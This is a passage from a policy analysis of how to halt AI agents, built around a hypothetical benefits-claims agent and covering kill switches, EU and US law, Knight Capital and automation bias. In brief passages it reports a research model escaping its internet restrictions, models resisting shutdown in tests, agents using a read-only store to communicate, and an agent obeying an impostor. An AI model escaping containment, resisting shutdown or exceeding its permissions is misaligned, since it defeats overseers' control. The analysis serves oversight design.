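The list is probably incomplete. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez treats that channel as another place to intervene. Closing it would have stopped the agents from communicating with one another, though each could have continued alone.

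None of the laws in force in Perez's survey covers the agent's server, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for a halt in several places at once. For the benefits agent, the most important of these gaps is the server. Nobody would cut a data centre's power to stop one agency's software. The host can shut down a single server in seconds, but the law does not require it to be ready to do so.

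### Who can halt the benefits agent

The agency owns the payments database, so it can reject the agent's commands there. This is the fastest way to protect claimants and needs nobody else's help, but the agent would still read claims and write to employers and landlords. The night manager could use this halt only if the agency had built a control for it. Otherwise, the manager would have to wait for a database administrator who starts work at nine.

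The vendor can do the most to stop the agent. It can withdraw each tool, stop new claims from reaching the agent, delete its queued commands and then shut down the program.

The model company can refuse to answer the vendor's requests, but unless the vendor labels each request by customer, this cuts off everyone who uses the vendor's products. It also may not stop the agent for long, because the vendor may have set the program to switch to another company's model when the usual one fails.

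The host can shut down the agent's server, but it can't see the claims, so it might do so after the agent has suspended a payment but before the agent has written the letter explaining why. If the vendor has set the program to restart automatically on another server, the host also has to block the restart.

Suppose the agency discovers the duplicated wages at 10 a.m. on the day when the agent suspends 212 payments. If the agent works at an even rate over 24 hours, it has already suspended about 88 of them. Any of these halts would prevent the other 124 suspensions but would not restore the payments already suspended.

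The 88 can be reversed only if the vendor has arranged in advance to store what each command changes. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. For the woman's claim, one group would contain the suspension, the new payment status and any letters waiting to go out. Reversing the group would restore her payment, but it couldn't undo a letter her landlord had already received.

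Delaying an action is often easier than undoing it. The agent suspended the woman's payment more than a week before her rent was due, and the agency gained nothing from the speed. If every suspension took effect 24 hours after the command, the agency could still cancel all 88 at 10 a.m. Such a delay would not suit every task. An agent that blocks suspected fraud on a bank transfer may have only minutes to act.

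### Pausing, restricting or shutting down

A full halt can hurt people too. The claims agent also approves claims, so shutting it down delays money for people the fault didn't affect. Of the 4,800 claims it handles in a day, only 212 (4.4%) involve suspending payments. If the vendor removes just the agent's permission to suspend payments and sends those cases to caseworkers, they receive about nine files an hour, compared with 200 under a full halt. At roughly an hour per file, the agency would need nine caseworkers on duty instead of 200.

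This option exists only if the vendor separated the permissions when it built the system. If the agent uses one login that can change any payment in any way, the agency can only leave the whole agent on or turn it off.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges the intermediate measures as a "containment ladder". An operator can slow down the agent's use of tools, cut it off from sensitive resources, or in critical cases trigger a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. A pause that keeps the agent's work intact suits an alert that may be false. Restricting a permission works when staff know which one is causing the damage. If an attacker has taken over the agent, or nobody understands what it is doing, a full halt is safer.

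### Immediate and ordered shutdown

Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, defines three stop categories:

- category 0 removes the power immediately;
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power;
- category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

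An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and which is safer depends on the machine. In a chemical plant, the running process may keep heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut plants down in a fixed sequence, with automatic systems as a further layer of protection.

A category 0 stop would cancel all the claims agent's logins and end the program at once, which could leave a payment suspended, a letter unsent and a log entry half written. In a category 1 stop, the program would finish or abandon the current claim, cancel its waiting commands and save the log before losing its logins. A category 2 stop corresponds to a pause.

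An ordered shutdown takes time, and the agent can do more harm before it finishes. If it takes three minutes, the agent processes another ten claims. The vendor can avoid most of this harm by combining the two approaches, so that the stop control immediately blocks new suspensions at the database and then shuts down everything else in order. Staff are unlikely to work out that sequence correctly at two in the morning, so the vendor has to write it into the software beforehand.

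### Permission that expires

Some researchers propose designing advanced chips to stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a licence key. Perez considers this a partial answer to the problem of companies judging for themselves when to stop, but points out that it depends on who decides whether to renew the key, and on what evidence.

A vendor can apply the same idea with ordinary software. The agent's permission to suspend payments could expire every hour unless a separate program had checked the previous hour's suspensions and found no anomalies, such as identical wage entries. A fault that the program detected would then lead to a halt even if no staff member had noticed it.

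The disadvantage is that the agent also stops when the renewal system breaks down and nothing else is wrong. In a benefits agency, that could leave people without money, so it makes sense to let the agent's power to withhold payments expire, but not its power to make them. Relying on a person to click "renew" every hour would also be a mistake, because the caseworker who confirmed the woman's suspension after four seconds would probably click just as quickly.

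### Controls outside the agent's reach

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists interruptibility among the ten principles in its companion report on agents. Under this principle, human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with these controls. Developers should build the shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning process, and deployers should decide how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. In the benefits case, the vendor and the agency would probably share that task.

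The principle covers reversal as well as stopping. It is non-binding guidance, but some regulators and companies have adopted similar positions. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends placing kill switches in a separate software layer that the agent cannot alter. Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the functions that let users close them.

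Telling an agent in its instructions to stop on request does not meet this standard, because the model may not comply. Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in controlled tests, although Perez cautions that the situations were artificial and cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Perez describes a case of the opposite failure, in which an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The stop control therefore has to verify who is giving the order and whether that person is entitled to give it, and the agent should have no part in that check.

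Attackers can target the stop mechanism itself. In 2017 investigators found malicious software that could reprogram the safety shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. For the claims agent, a sensible precaution is to put one stop control in the agency's database and another in the vendor's administration system, with separate passwords, and give the agent's login no rights over either.

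### Article 14(4)(e) and California's SB 1047

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, a provider must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and is among those the EU has postponed.

The Act does not define a safe state. The claims vendor could supply a button that ends the program cleanly, saves the log, and leaves 88 payments suspended. The vendor could argue that the *system* was then in a safe state, since it was doing no further harm. A claimant facing eviction would have a good argument against this, because Article 14 as a whole aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A legislature could settle the question by stating that a system is in a safe state only once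 its operator has identified the unfinished and harmful actions and can reverse those that are reversible.

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that a kill switch requires people to anticipate the events that should trigger it, and that a rollback requires a known safe state to return to. Neither may be possible with agents that work in new situations and take irreversible actions. The objection about triggers is strongest for automatic switches, since a person can press a button for a reason nobody foresaw. Whether rollback is possible depends on the agent. The claims agent's database can record what each payment was before the agent changed it, but emails that an assistant has sent to strangers can't be undone.

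They also find that Article 14 obliges the provider to design oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put them into practice. The vendor could therefore deliver a good stop control that the agency never connects to its database.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, the model itself, and all derivatives under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. Developers would have had to describe in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

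The definition is clearer than Article 14 about what has to stop, and the bill recognised that stopping can itself be dangerous. But the definition applied to the model and did not cover the tools through which a deployed agent acts. If the model company shut down its model completely, the claims program would still be running on the host's server, with whatever commands it had already received.

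### Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

Financial regulators already require firms to build controls of this kind. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012 Knight put new code on its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and a signal in the new system switched it on. The function no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

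The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the result in its 2013 order against the firm. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's first attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy after it stopped the router.

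Knight was already subject to the US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automated controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must keep those controls under its own direct and exclusive control and review how well they work at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

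Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. The case shows that a law can require the right control and still fail if nobody tests whether the control works.

EU law goes further and explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to stop. Since January 2018, such a firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel orders selectively. It must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market. This requirement resembles the AI Act's safe state, but it concerns the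 effects of a shutdown outside the machine.

Before using an algorithm, the firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. Every year it must evaluate and validate its systems, test its arrangements for continuing business after a failure, and run a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

A similar rule for the benefits agency would require it to be able to cancel every command the agent had issued that no other system had yet carried out. It would also cap suspensions. A cap of 300 a day would leave room above the usual 212 and prevent a fault from suspending 3,000 payments at once. The yearly test would have to include pressing the stop control and checking what happened at the database.

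The comparison has limits. Trading orders have a standard form and pass through a small number of venues, so one command can cancel them all. The claims agent is fairly similar because it uses only a few tools. A general-purpose assistant with a web browser may leave half-finished work on dozens of sites, many of which offer no way to cancel it. For such an assistant, the law would have to rely more on limiting in advance what it can do.

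### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI companies have been slower to commit to stop controls. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none included the ability to halt a running model as a design commitment. Microsoft came closer in its 2022 standard for responsible AI by asking developers to describe how they can turn a feature off and how long the change takes to reach every user.

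OpenAI found a weakness in its safeguards in September 2026, when a research model got past the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

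OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identification number. Whenever the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. Once someone cancels the authorisation, the software refuses further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store that helps the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

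If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. One of the largest AI companies thus applies the principle of expiring permission every day, which weakens the argument that it is impractical. However, a delay matters less for a research job than for a claimant, who often needs the money on time to pay rent.

The 35-second figure covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing, but not the models OpenAI serves to customers. Raj reports that those run on separate, more centralised infrastructure with its own systems for taking a model down. A vendor that built its claims agent on an OpenAI model therefore could not rely on this announcement to promise the agency a halt within 35 seconds.

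The halt also stops only the model's output; the rest of the research program may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The 35 seconds are measured from when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time people take to decide. At 200 claims an hour, the benefits agent would handle about two claims in 35 seconds and 500 in two and a half hours. In an incident like the one in September, almost all the damage would occur before anyone gave the order. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those halts followed a false alert.

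### Models that anyone can download

A company can halt a model only where it controls the servers. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. SB 1047 accounted for this by limiting a full shutdown to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

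If the claims vendor had built its agent on a downloaded model, the model company could not halt it. The agency might be no worse off, because the vendor would run both the model and the program and could stop them together. It would be worse if the fault lay in the model and hundreds of organisations were running their own copies, because each would have to learn of the fault and stop its own system.

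People who want to do harm are harder to stop. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computers controls the output, the program and the servers. Others can still close the accounts his agent uses, as a bank might, or block the agent from their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July. If he rents servers, the host can shut them down. Expiring chip licences might also stop him, but only if his chips had that mechanism built in, and no law yet requires manufacturers to include it.

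## When individuals, workers and deploying organisations may call a stop

The woman whose housing support stopped needs a human to take over her case before her rent is due on 1 April, which doesn't require halting the whole agent. A stop control in the agency's database helps her only if someone who can operate it is required to act on her objection.

The right to a human decision is the oldest legal tool for calling a stop. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces it to a French data law of 1978 and finds later versions in EU law, in China's 2021 privacy law and in an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023. Some versions ban certain automated decisions, some let people opt out, and others offer only an appeal. A ban would have kept the woman's payment going. An opt-out would have helped only if she had known to opt out beforehand, and she could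 have appealed only after the payment had stopped.

### Taking one case away from the machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU described the article as "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it, although the article's wording suggests that a person has to claim the right.

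In the case, a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving a poor credit score for her from the German company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, but the court treated the score itself as a decision because banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores. The benefits agency could use its log to check whether its caseworkers confirm the agent's suspensions just as regularly.

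The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third. For contracts and consent, the GDPR guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the GDPR doesn't set the same minimum for those measures. The claimant's access to a human may therefore depend on her country's law.

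Article 18 of the GDPR gives her something closer to a stop. If she disputes the accuracy of the second wage entry, she can generally demand that the agency stop using the entry until it has checked it. But the article has exceptions, including one for important public interests, and it doesn't require the agency to resume the payment.

The European Commission's proposed GDPR amendments would also loosen Article 22, partly by letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text in the Council had dropped the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its position on the wider GDPR package on 21 October. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the Council still had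 to negotiate the final wording with the Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position.

The United Kingdom has already moved from banning significant automated decisions towards letting people contest them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Organisations can now make such decisions on almost any lawful ground, with tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an agency should not be able to avoid these duties by having someone click to approve the decision after four seconds.

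Colorado's new law gives people human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses ten people a day could hardly call review unreasonable, but one that refuses ten thousand might, even though its mistakes affect more people. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring any organisation that automates decisions to budget for a minimum number of reviews.

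California's privacy regulations let people opt out of automated technology for significant decisions. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result, and there are further exceptions for some hiring and work decisions. If a business is already processing a person's data when they opt out, it has up to 15 working days, or about three weeks, to stop. That could be too slow for someone like the woman in the benefits case, whose rent was due eight days after the suspension, and the rules don't cover public agencies.

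None of these rules clearly requires an organisation to put a decision on hold while a human reviews it. The US Supreme Court imposed such a requirement for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it held that New York could not end a recipient's payments without first giving her a hearing. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because those did not depend on financial need. Housing support does depend on need, so *Goldberg* is the better model. If the claimant says that a listed fact is wrong, the agency should keep paying until a caseworker has checked it.

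### Why one successful challenge leaves the system running

If the woman wins her case, the other eight people whose wages Northgate Bakery reported twice will still have no support, and the bakery may report its April wages twice as well.

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that a government can settle individual cases and continue the practice they challenge. The welfare department had been averaging incomes since 2015 and automated the process further in 2016. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. This left the court nothing to decide, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

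Deanna Amato brought the next case. The department had claimed A$2,754 from her and taken her tax refund. It withdrew almost all of that debt too and repaid her, but the case continued over a small claim for interest. On 27 November 2019 the court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand was invalid because averaged income was not enough to show that she owed the money.

The order applied only to Amato's debt. Eight days earlier, when it knew it was about to lose, the government had already announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. In May 2020 it promised refunds. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, which the court approved in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a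 further A$475 million.

A duty to look for similar cases would have made it much harder to buy off one claimant at a time. Whenever a caseworker reverses one of the agent's decisions, the agency could be required, within one working day, to search the log for the same fault and pause the matching suspensions. In the bakery case, that search would find the other eight people. In Robodebt, the first tribunal decision rejecting an averaged debt would have triggered a search that returned nearly every debt in the scheme.

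### Emergency buttons and the right to refuse dangerous work

Some machines have a stop button that anyone nearby can press. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. About a dozen people walked past before someone called for help roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez recounts that some riders tried to help him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

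The transit authority responded with a campaign reminding riders that anyone may press the button. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that on 31 July an escalator at the same station caught a woman's clothing and a fellow rider stopped it. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The campaign may have made the difference, but two incidents are too few to establish that, and many riders would have heard about the death anyway.

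People may also press an obvious stop button for fun, and an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet. For that reason, Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, and it put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled. London makes it an offence to use an emergency system without reasonable cause. Perez points out that if everyone can reach a button, it may be impossible to trace who pressed it.

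A stop button that anyone can press suits AI systems whose danger a bystander can see and that can be stopped with little effect beyond the machine. Warehouse robots, delivery robots and lifting machines in care homes are good candidates. A driverless taxi could have one too, but it should pull over before it stops. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A physical switch that needs no password would solve that problem.

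The claims agent is a poor candidate for a stop button that anyone can press, because nobody can watch it make a mistake and a prank would delay 200 claims an hour. The claimant could instead have a "hold" button in her online account or on her letter that works only on her own case.

Workers usually know more than bystanders, but their legal protection mainly covers danger to themselves. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to climb onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague fell through it and died. The US Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects employees who refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. That rule does not protect a caseworker who refuses to confirm doubtful suspensions, because the work poses no physical danger to the caseworker.

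European law is broader. Under Article 8 of the EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety, employers must enable workers to act against serious and imminent danger to themselves *or other people* if they can't reach a superior. Employers may not penalise workers for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. A nurse who disconnected a malfunctioning AI-controlled infusion pump would have a good case. A threat to someone's ability to pay rent probably doesn't count as a danger to safety.

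California's refinery rules, which the state tightened after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, are a better model for office work. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. In the benefits agency, any caseworker could recommend that the AI agent stop suspending payments, and the shift manager would have to answer in writing within an hour. If the manager refused and more people lost money, there would be a record of who had known about the fault and when.

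### California's PAUSE Act for companion chatbots

Stopping an AI system for one user can also protect that user when they are in no state to ask for it. California's Assembly has passed the PAUSE Act, a bill on *companion chatbots*, systems that can sustain a social relationship with a user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) explains its two steps. If a user's messages reasonably indicate an intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot must warn the user and display a crisis line. If the operator's monitoring detects a second such message within 72 hours, the chatbot must stop replying until a human moderator has read the messages in context and decided what to do. The moderator must record the reasons.

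The first version of the bill had a fixed pause of 20 minutes, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The April amendment replaced it with human review but set no deadline for the moderator. A company with three moderators on a Saturday night could leave a distressed person waiting in a paused chat until Sunday. Some people would call the crisis line, as the bill intends. Others might have nobody else to talk to, and the committee accepts in its analysis that many users get comfort from these chatbots. A limit of perhaps 15 minutes would be sensible, after which the operator would have to put a trained person in the chat.

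The bill also covers intent to harm others, and the operator's policy may include notifying the authorities. Some users would probably stop being honest with the chatbot if they knew this. In the recorded opposition, the California Broadband & Video Association objects instead that the bill defines companion chatbots too broadly.

The bill reached the Senate on 21 May 2026. Three committee hearings were cancelled in June at its author's request, and it has not become law. In September, California enacted a separate law on children's safety with companion chatbots (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). State law already requires operators of such chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, but the protocol need not include a pause.

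### When a deployer must suspend a system

The agency sees more of what its agent does to claimants than anyone else, so the AI Act requires it to stop using the agent in some cases. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor a high-risk system using the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. The risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The EU has postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027.

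"Reason to consider" is a fairly low threshold, which suits an organisation that can't inspect the model. But the vendor writes the agency's monitoring instructions. If they cover only error messages and response times, the agency can follow them carefully and still miss the duplicated wages. The instructions should therefore list the faults that the vendor has found in testing and at other customers, and explain how each would appear in the agency's data.

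The duty to suspend use also refers to risks that arise from using a system in accordance with its instructions. If the agency ignores the instructions and lets the agent suspend payments that a caseworker should have checked, it breaks a different rule, but the duty to suspend use doesn't clearly apply. Perez adds that the article doesn't specify who inside the deployer may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when use may resume.

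Claimants can try to get the market surveillance authority to act by complaining under Article 85 of the EU AI Act. Anyone who has grounds to think that an organisation has infringed the Act may complain, even if they have suffered no harm. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or set a deadline. A GDPR complaint is stronger, because the complainant can ask a court to review the authority's decision in full, but it can still take years. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, the authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023.

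Contracts can fill some of these gaps sooner. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava describes companies that already ask AI vendors for the power to stop a product. They can no longer pull the plug themselves, because the software runs on someone else's machines, and larger companies don't always know when a vendor has switched on an AI feature. A public agency should have at least these terms in place before it buys:

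- the agency may order a halt without proving a fault first;
- the vendor offers separate halts for one claim, one permission and the whole agent;
- the vendor must complete each within a fixed time, which ends when the agency's database stops receiving commands;
- the vendor obtains matching promises from the model company and the host;
- the agency owes no penalty or minimum usage fee for a halt it ordered in good faith.

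The last term matters because a manager who knows a halt will cost the agency a month's fees will want to be very sure before calling one. A small municipality may lack the bargaining power to get all five terms, so it would make sense for a national purchasing body to negotiate them once for everyone.

### What human overseers notice and miss

Most of these powers depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. A caseworker can get through the day's 212 suspensions in 14 minutes by spending four seconds on each, whereas spending an hour on each would take 212 hours. If the nine duplicates are the only mistakes, a caseworker who confirms every suspension without reading it will be right 96% of the time, so an agency that measures only accuracy will see no problem.

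People tend to defer to automated advice, which researchers call *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

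Experience helps less than one might expect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
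| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

These participants knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. They also saw far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, which should have made them more suspicious.

Public officials may behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks, which had probably made them more cautious.

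The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers used a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated because of a technical fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The caseworker in the benefits agency would need to see the two wage reports side by side on the screen to have the same chance of spotting an error.

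People who notice a problem don't always call a stop. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Pilots are trained, have a clear rule to follow and put their own lives at risk by continuing. A shift manager who has to explain a backlog to a minister is unlikely to be more willing to stop an AI system.

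Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't perform the checks these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it may use a system, and to submit that evidence to public review. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do. Otherwise the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame without having had control.

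Changing the task can help too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested designs that made 199 participants think before relying on AI advice, for instance by deciding for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The agency could hide the agent's recommendation until the caseworker had entered the claimant's income. It could also plant a few known errors among the real cases, as airports do with images of fake weapons in baggage scans, and measure how many the caseworkers catch. Neither method works if the agency still expects 212 reviews in 14 minutes.

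### Matching the evidence to the scope of the stop

Letting one person stop a system may harm others who rely on it. A claimant who halted the whole claims agent over her own case would delay payments to thousands of people. That is a good reason not to let her halt the whole agent, but it hardly applies to letting her put her own suspension on hold.

A simple calculation shows how much the scope matters. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is justified, *H* the harm that a stop would then prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile if

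*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose a caseworker's hour costs €40, and the agency can recover any support it did not owe. A hold on the woman's case costs €40 and may save her €610, so it is worthwhile if her objection has more than about a 7% chance of being right. Her statement that she was paid once should easily raise the chance above that.

The figures for a full halt look very different. Caseworkers would have to put in 200 hours of work for every hour that the agent was off, at a cost of €8,000. The agent makes about nine suspensions an hour, so the halt would protect at most about €5,400 in payments, even if every suspension were wrong. Taking away only the agent's permission to suspend would protect the same payments for roughly €350 an hour. The calculation leaves out evictions, which cost far more than a month's support, and it ignores the people whose approvals would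 be late. But it suggests a sensible order:

| What stops | Who may call it | Evidence needed | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspension | The claimant | Her statement that a listed fact is wrong | An hour of a caseworker's time |
| Suspensions with the same suspected fault | Any caseworker | One confirmed error, and a log search that finds similar cases | A few hours of checking |
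| All suspensions | The shift manager | Three confirmed errors with one cause in a day, or errors that nobody can explain | Nine caseworkers on duty around the clock |
| The whole agent | The agency's head, or the shift manager if the head can't be reached | Signs that approvals are wrong too, or that an outsider controls the agent | 200 delayed claims an hour |

The numbers in such a table need checking against the system's real workload, because a threshold that sounds cautious may never be reached. This agent makes only nine suspensions on an ordinary day, so it would not reach a threshold of ten wrongful suspensions in an hour.

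Claimants' holds should count towards the higher levels. If five people press "hold" before noon and all report a duplicated wage, the software can group their objections and alert the shift manager, who then doesn't have to wait for an engineer to find the pattern. Some people will press it just to delay a suspension they deserve. The agency can limit each person to one hold per decision and recover the money afterwards, and it will lose little if caseworkers answer within a day.

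## When governments and courts may order a stop

Someone outside the agency needs the power to order a stop, because the claimant's "hold" button and the shift manager's order both depend on the agency's cooperation. Australia's welfare department kept averaging incomes for years after tribunal members had rejected the method, and an agency that has promised its minister savings may be just as slow to halt its claims agent.

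Few AI laws give governments or courts the power to order a stop. Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI, and found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement. The survey left out laws on activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban an output, such as sexual deepfakes. Perez counted an instrument as having a stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required a system's builder to make a halt possible. Perez also counted orders to end a violation if obeying them could mean switching the service off, but did not count suspending a single user.

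Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. Counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards and company frameworks, few of which could be legally binding. The headline figure therefore makes legislators look somewhat more negligent than they are.

Only three of the seven binding instruments apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older Korean law. The other four, from China, Korea and California, restrict a service or a customer's licence. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, if a customer alters a company's AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the company must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

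Perez's incident study suggests that missing legal powers matter. In 632 of the incidents where nobody stopped the system, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. The pattern was reversed for autonomous agents, where 5 of 35 cases lacked the authority and 30 lacked the technology. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, so they are a weak guide to office software like the claims agent. Perez also classed deepfakes as a legal gap by convention, which raises the count of incidents lacking legal authority.

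### Stop powers in the EU, Korea, Vietnam and China

| Law | Trigger | Target | Who gives the order | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | A system poses a risk, breaks the Act's rules or lacks required paperwork | The system's sale and use | National market surveillance authority | Reasons, and normally a hearing first |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | A general-purpose model's availability | European Commission | EU courts |
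| Korea, informatization law | Imminent harm to life or body | A service in operation | The head of any central government agency | The recipient may refuse for good cause |
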